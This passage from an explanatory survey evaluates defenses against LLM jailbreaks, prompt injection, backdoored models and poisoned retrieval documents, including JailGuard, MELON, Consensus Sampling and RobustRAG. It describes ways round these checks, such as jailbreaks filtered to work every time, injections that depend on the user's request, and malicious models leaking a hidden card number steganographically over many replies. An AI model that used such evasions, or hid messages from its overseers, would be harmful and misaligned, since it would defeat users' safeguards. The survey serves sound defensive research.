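On Llama 2, each of the three attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time with the new defense, and the InstructionFollow score fell from 36.6% to 33.6%. On GPT-3.5, the defense cut PAIR's success rate from 56% to 12% and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 64% to 31%, and the InstructionFollow score fell from 63.2% to 61.2%.

The repair step accounts for most of the improvement over SmoothLLM. With the disruption alone, GCG still succeeded 7.2% of the time on Vicuna and 10.3% on Qwen2.5. With SemanticSmooth, which is essentially the repair step without the disruption, the rates were 2.2% and 2.4%. Adding the disruption helps a little more, most clearly against AutoDAN-Turbo.

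The adaptive test used only PAIR, run directly against the defended models. It succeeded 22% of the time on Vicuna, 2% on Llama 2, 12% on Qwen2.5 and 16% on GPT-3.5, hardly more often than the ready-made prompts. Lin and colleagues explain that attacks like GCG can't adapt to a defense without usable gradients. But AutoDAN-Turbo had worked on GPT-3.5, whose weights are secret, so it probably could have been run adaptively too. It was the most successful attack on this defense, so an adaptive test with it would have been more informative.

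### What the 2026 theorem guarantees

The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about voting. Let a again be the chance that the model refuses one altered copy. A vote over n copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

a ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2n))

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.89. So if the model refuses each copy at least 89% of the time, the vote refuses at least 95% of the time. With 100 copies the threshold falls to 0.62, and as the number of copies grows it approaches 1/2 from above.

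The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. Lin and colleagues call the result tight, but by the exact binomial sum, a refusal rate of about 70% per copy is already enough for ten copies. The theorem is correct as a sufficient condition, but it only restates a basic property of majority voting, which makes the more likely outcome for each copy even more likely in the final vote.

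The theorem takes *a* as given, so it doesn't show whether *a* stays above the threshold when someone is trying to lower it. A masking certificate limits how far an attacker can lower it, but here an attacker can write any prompt, and the theorem doesn't apply if the model refuses only 40% of the prompt's repaired copies. The experiments include many such failures. PAIR succeeded 20% of the time on Vicuna even with the full defense, which couldn't happen with ten copies if every prompt met the 89% condition.

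Lin and colleagues try to connect a to the amount of noise by assuming that

a(q) ≥ a(0) + L · q

where q is the share of the prompt that the noise disturbs. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, whereas this formula needs the refusal rate to rise at least that fast. If a starts at zero and the defender disturbs 10% of the prompt, every extra percentage point of noise would have to add about nine points to the refusal rate. That is another assumption that attacks are fragile, with L in place of k, and the attacker has as much influence over one as over the other.

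## Disagreement between samples as a sign of attack

If a model complies with a harmful prompt in eight of ten samples and refuses in two, a majority vote gives the user a harmful answer. A defender could instead treat the disagreement as a warning and withhold the answer. Unlike a majority vote, this can work even when most samples are wrong.

### Why an attack might scatter the answers

Safety training pushes a model toward refusing a harmful request, while its training to follow instructions pushes it toward answering. A jailbreak has to overcome the push toward refusing, and automatic searches typically stop at the first prompt that does. Many of the prompts they find will therefore only just work, and a new sample or a small change in wording can bring the refusal back. One example is the jailbreak mentioned earlier that worked five times out of ten. A question about the boiling point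 of water creates no such conflict, so the model's answers to it should agree.

Suppose a jailbreak works 80% of the time and the defender takes ten samples. A majority vote, with ties counted as refusals, blocks it only 3% of the time. An alarm that goes off whenever some samples comply and others refuse catches it 89% of the time, since all ten comply only 11% of the time (0.8^10).

If every answer is either a refusal or compliance, this alarm is equivalent to the strict rule described earlier. Both let an answer through only when no sample is a refusal, so they cause the same false refusals. Disagreement is more useful when a successful attack produces no refusals. For example, a prompt injection might make a spam filter label a scam as "not spam". Nothing in that answer looks harmful, but the defender may notice that the label changes when the wording of the message does.

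To compare longer answers, the defender has to decide which of them mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which researchers first used to detect made-up facts, does this by sorting the answers into groups by meaning. In one version, two answers belong together if each implies the other. If a share p_c of the answers is in group c, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_c p_c · log₂ p_c

For ten answers split evenly between two meanings, both shares are 0.5 and each group contributes half a bit.

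| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All with one meaning | 0 bits |
| Split 9 to 1 | 0.47 bits |
| Split 8 to 2 | 0.72 bits |
| Split 7 to 3 | 0.88 bits |
| Split 5 to 5 | 1 bit |
| All with different meanings | 3.32 bits |

A harmless request could easily get the highest score in the table. If the request is for a group chat name, for example, ten samples may give ten different suggestions. The score also doesn't depend on whether most of the samples are refusals or harmful answers, so one harmful answer among nine refusals gets the same score as one refusal among nine harmful answers.

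The threshold matters a lot. If the alarm requires more than 0.8 bits, the samples have to split at least as evenly as 7 to 3, and the jailbreak that works 80% of the time triggers it in only 32% of cases.

### Altering the prompt and comparing the answers

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for disagreement between altered copies of a prompt. It makes eight copies, and the model answers each one. About half the copies get "[Mask]" inserted at random places, mostly in the sentences with the most repeated words, because long role-playing jailbreaks tend to repeat a character's name. The other copies get extra punctuation or are translated into a random language and back.

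The program turns each answer into a list of numbers by averaging standard numerical codes for its words, and measures how similar it is to each of the eight answers. It then rescales each answer's eight similarities to add up to 1. If Q_i(k) is the rescaled similarity between answers i and k, the difference between answers i and j is

D(i, j) = Σ_k Q_i(k) · log(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k))

If any pair scores 0.02 or more, JailGuard blocks the prompt. It also blocks the prompt if all eight answers contain refusal phrases, since unanimous refusals would otherwise make the prompt look harmless.

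The test set had 2,000 jailbreaks and 2,000 prompt injections, all of which had worked on GPT-3.5, and 6,000 ordinary questions. JailGuard detected 86.1% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 13.8% of the ordinary questions. The best version of SmoothLLM detected 45% of the attacks, with false alarms on about 6% of the ordinary questions. An image version of JailGuard, tested on the model MiniGPT-4, detected 88% of attacks, with false alarms on 21% of harmless inputs.

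Part of JailGuard's advantage may come from being stricter. A single unusual answer out of eight can trigger it, whereas SmoothLLM needs most of the copies to produce refusals. When Zhang and colleagues kept their altered copies but replaced the comparison of answers with SmoothLLM's vote over refusal phrases, detection fell to 42%. They didn't try blocking a prompt whenever any copy produces a refusal, which might have caught many of the same jailbreaks. That rule wouldn't help much with injections, because the answers usually contain no refusals.

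These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the alterations and the threshold on 70% of the test data and reported results for all of it. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice. Attacks made up 40% of the test set, and about four in five alarms were correct. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 160 false alarms for every attack caught.

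Using more copies doesn't solve this. In a smaller test, detection rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32, but accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell. With enough copies, even a harmless question is likely to get one oddly worded answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. Most copies got the same short answer, but one got a longer explanation of both polar regions, different enough to set off the alarm.

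The adaptive test of JailGuard was limited. For 200 attacks, the researchers added harmless text full of repeated words so that JailGuard would put its "[Mask]" strings in the wrong sentences. Detection fell by at most six percentage points. But an attacker would do better to look for a prompt that gets the same harmful answer from every altered copy. Some of the attacks that JailGuard missed already did this. One asked for help with a story about a character who carries valuables across a border, and the model treated it as an ordinary writing request.

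### Sampling the same prompt several times

A defender can also leave the prompt unchanged and rely on the model's own randomness. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) sampled up to five answers from several small models for each prompt, using the public test set JailbreakBench. The more answers they sampled, the more prompts produced at least one harmful answer, with most of the increase in the first three samples.

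Luo and Gowda compared two detectors. One looks for telltale words in the answers. The other simplifies the method in *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025), which compares answers with the expected safe behavior, using a score sensitive to words like "not", and picks out the unusual ones. The second detector caught more of the harmful answers but raised many more false alarms, although they give no rates for either. They think that with a well-aligned model, ordinary variation between safe answers hides the few harmful ones.

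The word-based detector also had trouble when attacks were rare. On Google's Gemma, where about 2% of cases were harmful, its precision averaged about 5% across possible thresholds, so most of its alarms would be false. It had largely learned to recognize instructional phrases such as "here are", which also appear in polite refusals that list places to get help.

The evidence is thin, because only 16 attacks succeeded against one of the weaker models with three samples per prompt, and only four succeeded against Gemma. The study also used simple rules to decide which answers counted as harmful. It supports testing a model with several samples more strongly than it supports treating disagreement between samples as a sign of attack.

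### Actions that ignore the user's request

For an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, an action that stays the same when the user's request changes may be a better sign of attack than one that varies. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's appointments, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. If the attack works, the agent will probably send that email whatever the user asked for.

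*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a defense on this idea. At each step, the program runs the model a second time with the same retrieved material, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds. If the agent's next tool call closely matches one from the neutral runs, the program stops the agent before it acts. The program also compares against calls from earlier neutral runs, because an agent may finish part of the user's task before it turns to the injected task.

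The researchers used AgentDojo, a test set with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. The attack figures below are averages over four standard ways of wording the injection.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, MELON | Tasks done without attack, no defense | Tasks done without attack, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
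| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to fetch instructions from elsewhere and follow them, for example from a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these cases real security risks, but a user who wants an agent to work through a to-do list would still see the alarms as failures. GPT-4o completed 12 fewer harmless tasks with the defense, so the nine alarms can't explain the whole loss. Repeating the user's request in the prompt recovered most of the loss, raising the completion rate to 76.3% while attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time.

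An alarm ends the whole task, so an attacker can still disrupt the agent. MELON reduced the success rate of the most effective injection against GPT-4o from 51% to 1%, but the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under this attack also fell, from 54% to 33%.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at 66 attacks that got past MELON, which compares only tool calls. In 73% of them, the agent did the harm in its written answer, for instance by recommending an expensive purchase.

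The paper's full title calls the defense "provable", which refers to a version that averages the comparison over n different neutral requests. Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for hijacked ones, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of an error is at most

exp(−2n · 0.2²)

For n = 100 this is about 0.03%, slightly higher than the paper reports. Like the voting theorem for Disrupt-and-Rectify, the guarantee assumes that the attack stays on the detectable side of the threshold, and an adaptive attacker would try to get to the other side.

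None of the four injections was adapted to MELON. An attacker who knew about the neutral run could write an instruction that applies only if the user has asked about appointments. The neutral run wouldn't meet that condition, so the two runs would differ, as they do for a harmless task.

### Answers that ignore the rest of the input

STRIP, a test for backdoors in image classifiers, also treats unusual agreement as a sign of attack. The defender blends the incoming picture with many unrelated pictures and classifies each blend. A normal photo of a cat, blended with photos of trucks, dogs and ships, should get a variety of labels. But if the photo contains a trigger that makes the classifier answer "airplane", most of the blends will probably get that label.

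The program measures this with entropy, calculated over labels instead of meanings. If ten blends are spread evenly over five labels, the entropy is 2.3 bits, while ten "airplane" labels give 0. Low entropy suggests an attack. The defender can choose the false-alarm rate by testing clean pictures and setting a threshold that only, say, 1% of them fall below. The number of attacks caught then depends on the trigger. An attacker who knows about STRIP can look for a trigger that stops working when blended, or plant one that works only on certain kinds of picture.

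This works only if the blending replaces much of the original content. If a defender only rewords a factual question, a normal chatbot should keep giving the same answer, so low entropy would not be evidence of an attack.

### The consistency confound

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a direct test of whether semantic entropy can detect jailbreaks. They were studying how well AI can do research, so AI agents planned the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the paper, with little human help. The original hypothesis was that a jailbreak would produce conflicting answers. For example, if someone asked for a napalm recipe in the form of a grandmother's story, five samples might include refusals, instructions and vague hedges.

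The experiments, on Llama and Qwen models, didn't support this. *The Consistency Confound*, the resulting paper, reports that semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts in two test sets, and that simpler measures of variation did better. In 73% to 97% of the misses, entropy was low because the model's refusals were so similar. The paper calls this the consistency confound. Better safety training tends to make refusals more alike, so harmful prompts become harder to detect this way.

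Most of these misses did no harm, though, because the user got only refusals. JailGuard's separate rule for unanimous refusals would also catch many of them. The remaining misses are more worrying because they could include jailbreaks that produced harmful answers every time. They make up at most about a quarter of the harmful prompts (27% of 98%), and some may have produced mixed answers that scored just below the threshold.

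The paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that requires an AI system as first author. The AI agents looked for an explanation only after their first experiment failed, so they had not set out to test the consistency confound. They also grouped answers by numerical similarity instead of checking whether the answers implied each other, and the results were very sensitive to the settings. Another version of semantic entropy might do better, but it would still score ten identical refusals near zero.

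### Jailbreaks that work every time

To get past an alarm that requires k samples to agree, a jailbreak has to work k times in a row. Monteuuis and colleagues proposed a measure of this called consistency for attack success (CAS). If r_j is 1 when verdict j is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, then

CAS = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_k

which is 1 only if all k verdicts are "harmful". If each sample has an independent chance h of producing a harmful answer, the chance of k in a row is h^k.

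| Success rate per sample (h) | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The alarm therefore works well against marginal jailbreaks and poorly against reliable ones. It also gives attackers a reason to look for reliable ones.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. But the rates didn't fall when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the whole drop came from randomness in the judge. This suggests that the judge was mostly scoring the same answer repeatedly, in which case the drop would be weak evidence of how much the model's own answers vary.

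The second experiment by Monteuuis and colleagues is more relevant to an alarm based on disagreement. An ordinary attack search keeps a prompt as soon as it works once. They describe a stricter search that submits each candidate ten times, with different random seeds, and keeps it only if the judge labels every answer harmful. This filter raised the share of attacks that passed ten later verdicts by 12 to 30 percentage points. With the filter, most of the PAIR prompts, and those from a related attack called TAP, lost very little under repeated judging.

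The size of the gain is uncertain because the main text describes a test set of only ten prompts, each of which accounts for ten percentage points. Still, an attacker could use the same filter to get past a disagreement check with only extra queries and a judge.

Some attacks don't produce disagreement even when the defender removes much of the prompt. When Pratap and colleagues erased up to half of the tokens, the outcomes were all safe for 84% of prompts and all unsafe for the other 16%. Factual mistakes can also be consistent across samples. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that an overconfident model may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that answers from different models disagree more in such cases.

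### Harmless prompts with mixed verdicts

A disagreement check can also block harmless prompts near the edge of what a model will answer because, as with the strict rule, a single mistaken refusal among the copies can be enough.

Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral refused some harmless prompts but accepted close paraphrases of them. They chose prompts that automatic filters rated as neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, and a nurse's question about overdoses might get a similar rating. JailGuard was tested on harmless questions from general instruction sets, so its false-alarm rate of 13.8% may underestimate the rate for a service that gets many borderline questions.

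Safety classifiers are also sensitive to wording. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five, including OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4, and found that at their default thresholds they reject paraphrases of harmless prompts. Punjabi proposes a permutation test, which assumes that harmless paraphrases are interchangeable. If a new prompt is no different from 19 harmless paraphrases, its score has at most a 5% chance of being the single highest of the 20. A detector that flags a prompt only when it has the single highest score therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

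The same idea could work for disagreement scores. The defender would compare a prompt's score with scores for similar harmless prompts, instead of using one threshold for every topic. This would limit false alarms on borderline questions, but it would miss attacks that produce no more disagreement than those questions do.

### What the defender changes

A successful prompt injection makes the output depend on the injected text instead of the user's request. This can make outputs either differ or stay the same, depending on what the defender changes in the input. JailGuard changes the wording around the injection, which may stop it from working in some copies, so the answers differ. MELON leaves the injection intact and removes the user's request, so a hijacked agent takes the same action as before.

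| Attack | What the defender changes | Warning sign | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Nothing, or small details of wording | The model refuses some copies and answers others | A jailbreak that works on every copy |
| Prompt injection | Small details of wording | The answers differ | An injection that survives the changes |
| Prompt injection | The user's request | The action stays the same | An injection that acts through text or depends on the request |
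| Backdoor | Most of the input other than the trigger | The answer stays the same | A trigger that stops working when the rest changes |

The two checks for prompt injection could complement each other. An injection sturdy enough to survive rewording is also more likely to work when the user's request is missing, where MELON can catch it. To get past both checks, an injection would have to survive rewording and still depend on the request, or do its harm in text. But running both could interrupt as many as 23% of harmless requests, given their published false alarm rates of 13.8% and 9.3%.

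## Agreement among several models or sources

Comparing one model's samples with each other can't reveal a fault that affects all of them. If someone has planted a backdoor in the model, its trigger can produce the same harmful answer in every sample. A defender with several independent models or sources of information can instead check whether the others would have produced the same answer.

### Faults that don't show in the output

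The best argument for requiring agreement among several models or sources is that inspecting an output can't reveal every fault. A model can use steganography to hide a message, such as a user's credit card number, in an ordinary-looking picture or paragraph. Cryptographers have proved that nobody without the key can detect some of these schemes. Long programs can contain security holes that are just as hard to spot. A judge that reads the output, like the one in SmoothLLM, can't catch such faults, however capable it is.

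Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that different models give the same text. Suppose one model writes a text, and a second model from another company would have written the same text with about the same probability. Using that text is then hardly riskier than using the second model alone, even if the first is malicious. A text with a hidden message usually fails this test. The message determined the wording, so the model that hid it gives that exact text a much higher probability than other models do.

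The defender needs to know that enough of the models are trustworthy, but not which ones. The drawback is that this method discards an excellent answer if only one model would give it. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the model with the excellent answer could also be the malicious one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved and that turned out to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency.

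Some evidence suggests that agreement between different models is a better sign that an answer is correct than agreement among one model's answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took 12 candidate answers from one model to each of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. A majority vote among the candidates chose the right answer 37% of the time. The answer that a panel of models from different developers agreed on was right 57% of the time, the highest rate possible with those candidates. The models have to work separately, though, because *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that debating a question can lead models to agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

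### How Consensus Sampling works

The defender has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe. The algorithm must be able to draw answers from every model and to compute the probability that each model gives to any answer, including answers that other models wrote. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability of that answer under all k models, and sort these probabilities from lowest to highest.
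3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and return the answer with a probability equal to the result.
4. If the answer was rejected, start again, for up to R rounds in total.
5. If all R rounds fail, abstain.

Averaging only the lowest probabilities in step 3 prevents a few malicious models from getting a harmful answer accepted, because the average excludes any very high probability they give it.

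Suppose there are three models, two of them safe, and three possible answers, of which C is harmful.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of all three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of acceptance, once drawn | 75% | 67% | 0% |

A service that picked a model at random would return C 30% of the time. Consensus Sampling draws C just as often but never returns it, because two of the three models give it no probability at all. In each round, the algorithm returns A with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and B with probability 0.2. The sum of these, called Z, is the chance that a round succeeds, here 0.5. With R = 3, the chance of abstaining is

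(1 − Z)^R = 0.5³ = 12.5%

The user gets A 52.5% of the time and B 35% of the time. The malicious model still has a little influence. It gives B no probability, which reduces B's share of the returned answers to 40%, compared with an average of 45% for the two safe models.

### The bound on risk

Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If U is any set of harmful answers, p_i(U) is the chance that model i produces one of them, and q(U) is the chance that the algorithm returns one, then

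q(U) ≤ R · (1/s) · Σ p_i(U), summed over the s safest models

The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of returning a given answer is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. The average over all k models cancels, which leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities. That average is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all the harmful answers and at most R rounds gives the bound. The proof doesn't require a list of the answers in U, so the theorem also covers kinds of harm that the defender hasn't thought of.

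If each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of inserting a hidden flaw, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000. The bound is much less useful when the safe models fail often. If a jailbreak works on them 20% of the time, the bound for five rounds is 100%.

More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a weaker risk bound. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on one of these without doing worse on the other. The risk bound holds even if most of the models are malicious, but a malicious majority can make the algorithm abstain every time. With a safe majority, the abstention rate depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is found by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible answer and adding these up. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

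If two of three models are safe, Z is at least half the overlap, so an overlap of 0.2 guarantees only that Z is at least 0.1. Getting the abstention rate below 1% could then take 44 rounds, and the risk bound would be 44 times the risk of the safe models.

The researchers tried Consensus Sampling on pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated pictures normally and a third hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but the algorithm returned none. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 10% with three and none with four.

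The test was easy, and Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. Both normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source assigned a probability of 1 to its own picture and 0 to everything else. Because the test used only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%.

### Long texts, repeated calls and shared jailbreaks

Low overlap between models is the main obstacle for chatbots, because small differences in style add up over a long text. Suppose two honest models each write 100 words and choose between two synonyms for every word. One model picks the first synonym 60% of the time, and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for a single word but about 4% for the whole text.

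Real models may do better than this, since a model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments on copyright protection in which even models trained by the same method had little overlap. They expect more overlap for short or tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision. They also suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer with hints from larger ones, so that every version stays close to what the small model would write. Nobody has yet shown that this works for ordinary chat.

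Safety filters give yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a defender has three filters, one of which has a backdoor, and a prompt contains the trigger. The two filters without the backdoor would each allow the prompt 2% of the time, and the one with it would allow the prompt 98% of the time. A filter picked at random would allow it 34% of the time, while Consensus Sampling with three rounds would allow it 3.4% of the time.

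If a jailbreak gets past the three filters 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, a filter picked at random would allow it 80% of the time, and Consensus Sampling would allow it 83% of the time. Like a majority vote, the algorithm makes things slightly worse when most of the models are wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreaks work on many models and think the method is better suited to backdoors. An attacker would have to put the same trigger in more than k − s of the models to get a backdoor past it.

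Malicious models can also leak information a little at a time. The user gets one of R answers or an abstention, and the proof shows that this choice is all the malicious models can control. It can carry at most

log₂(R + 1) bits

per response. With R = 3 that is 2 bits, so leaking the card number in the picture test, which takes 67 bits, would need at least 34 responses. That protects a single reply well, but a user could easily get 34 replies in a day.

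### Answering instead of abstaining

A month after Consensus Sampling, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposed Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. It saves every rejected answer with its chance of acceptance. If all R rounds fail, it keeps the answers with the highest chances, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, and it returns the answer with the largest total.

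Its risk is at most

R · μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U)

where μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models and ρ(U) is the chance that the final step returns something harmful. The method assumes a safe majority and enough overlap to make (1 − Z)^R negligible. That is a strong assumption for long texts. If Z is 0.001, then 100 rounds will all fail 90% of the time, and the final step will choose most of the answers.

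A malicious model can also manipulate the final step more easily, because that step favors high probabilities and the model can assign whatever probabilities it likes. In the example with A, B and C, the algorithm reaches this step 12.5% of the time. If at least two of the three rejected answers are C, the algorithm keeps C as one of its two candidates and returns it, because model 3 gave it a probability of 0.9. The new method therefore returns C about 8.1% of the time, whereas the original never does.

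The experiments used simulated models. The researchers took probabilities from Qwen models to represent the safe models and altered those probabilities to represent the unsafe ones. They then counted how often the returned answer came from a safe model.

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Abstention | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Original | 20% | 72% | 8% |
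| A minority | Reliable | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Colluding | Original | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Colluding | Reliable | 68% | 0% | 32% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents this as a fivefold gain in safety, but its measure counts an abstention as a failure. The last column, the remainder after the other two, shows that users would get about twice as many answers from unsafe models, though a larger share of the answers they get would come from safe models. Which method is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than no answer. For code that might contain a hidden security hole, abstaining is probably better.

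### Agreement on each token

Requiring agreement on one token at a time avoids the problem of overlap over a whole text. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use this approach to protect a model from bad training data. They train a separate copy of a base model on each supplier's data. The copies then write new training answers together. For each possible next token, the program takes the lowest probability that any copy gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. A fresh copy of the base model learns from the new answers, so users need only one model.

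In one test, data from two suppliers taught the models to end every answer with a joke. Each supplier's data also taught a different prefix, "Eagle:" or "Topaz:". The final model kept the jokes and mostly dropped the prefixes. The method assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted behavior than teach any one unwanted behavior.

Narang and colleagues compare their method with Consensus Sampling, but their method doesn't have the same guarantee. Because of the rescaling, the copies never abstain, so if they agree on almost nothing, a token with a tiny shared probability can become the most likely choice. A variant uses the base model's probability for a token unless the copies have all changed it in the same direction.

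### Poisoned documents

The independent sources can also be documents. Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. One bad document can spoil the answer. Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza because of an unreliable web page, and an attacker can cause such errors deliberately by putting false statements or a prompt injection in a document.

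*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately for each document, so a poisoned document can affect only the answer based on it. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the defense takes a majority vote. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten documents. If the nine clean documents produce six votes for "Everest" and three for "K2", the attacker's single vote can't change the winner. If they split five to four, it can force a tie. The attacker can't change the winner whenever its lead among the clean documents is greater than the number of poisoned ones. This holds whatever the poisoned documents contain, even if the attacker knows how the defense works.

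For free-form answers, one version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords that appear often enough and has the model write a final answer from them, without the documents. In the main tests with ten documents, a keyword had to appear in at least two answers. A single poisoned document could not introduce "Fuji" by itself, but it could supply the second occurrence of a word that appeared in only one of the other answers. To certify a question, the program tries every combination of these borderline words and checks that each final answer is right.

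Another version combines the answers token by token. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model gives when it reads each document separately. Since a probability is never more than 1, m poisoned documents can't overturn a token's lead of more than m.

These results are for Llama 2 7B, using the keyword version or, for multiple-choice questions, a plain vote. One of the ten documents was poisoned.

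| Task | No attack, no defense | No attack, RobustRAG | Certified | Prompt injection, no defense | Prompt injection, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% | not reported | not reported |
| News questions, short answer | 61% | 64% | 34% | 1% | 64% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | 57% | 56% | 31% | 2% | 55% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 72 | 62 | 46 | 18 | 59 |

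The certified figures are much lower than the accuracy under the actual attack, and the true worst case is between the two. Each figure comes from 100 questions, or 50 for the biographies.

A search engine can't use these certificates to guarantee an individual answer, because calculating a certificate requires the correct answer and documents that are known to be clean. The certificates show how the defense would perform on a set of test questions. The guarantee disappears when half of the documents are poisoned. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, and it isn't designed for questions that require combining facts from different documents.

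### Newer ways to combine documents

Reducing answers to keywords loses a lot of information, as the biography scores show. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the documents whole. The model again answers from each document separately, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and gives that set to the main model. If two sets are the same size, it picks the one with higher-ranked search results, because it is harder for an attacker to get a document ranked highly.

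With GPT-4o-mini, biographies written using this defense scored 80 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61 for RobustRAG and 81 with no defense. When the lowest-ranked of ten documents contained a prompt injection, the scores were 79 with this defense, 61 for RobustRAG and 10 with no defense.

Shen and colleagues proved that if at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned, the chance of choosing a poisoned one falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. But the proof requires the contradiction checker to become more accurate as documents are added. The share of honest pairs it wrongly flags as contradictory must stay below 5.6% with nine honest documents and below about 3% with 16. The checker they used has an error rate of about 9% on a standard test. That test is harder than avoiding false contradictions, so the checker might still be accurate enough, but the theorem doesn't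 establish that it is.

The proof also assumes that a poisoned document leads to an answer that contradicts the answers from the unpoisoned documents. This assumption makes sense if the attacker wants the model to recommend a different product, but it fails if the poisoned document gives the right answer and adds a link to a malicious website, since nothing in the other documents contradicts the link.

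*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms small groups of documents and uses embeddings to represent each group as a point. It finds the group at the center of the smallest ball containing more than half of the points, and passes a weighted average of that group's embeddings to the model, so the model doesn't have to answer once per document. On MS MARCO dataset questions with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

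The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of poison. With ten documents in groups of two, it can tolerate two poisoned documents, which leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but not three, which leave only 21. The theorem limits how far the attacker can move the center, measured as an angle between embeddings. It doesn't show that the model's answer stays the same, so it is weaker than RobustRAG's certificate. Tan and colleagues also say that clean and poisoned texts needn't be clearly separated in the embeddings, but later rely on such a separation to argue that the center stays among the clean texts.

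*RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for documents that stand out inside a separate encoder model. It also has a certificate, which requires an honest majority, and it assumes that the attacker can't query the encoder. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious clusters of similar documents and has no certificate. It works less well when only a few documents are poisoned, which is the case that RobustRAG handles best. It can also flag honest agreement as a coordinated attack. Ten news sites that print the same agency report, which are not really independent sources, might look much like ten pages by one attacker.

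### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who has only one model, from a company that may not be trustworthy, has no other model to compare it with. The defender may also be unable to find a backdoor by looking for one, since Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

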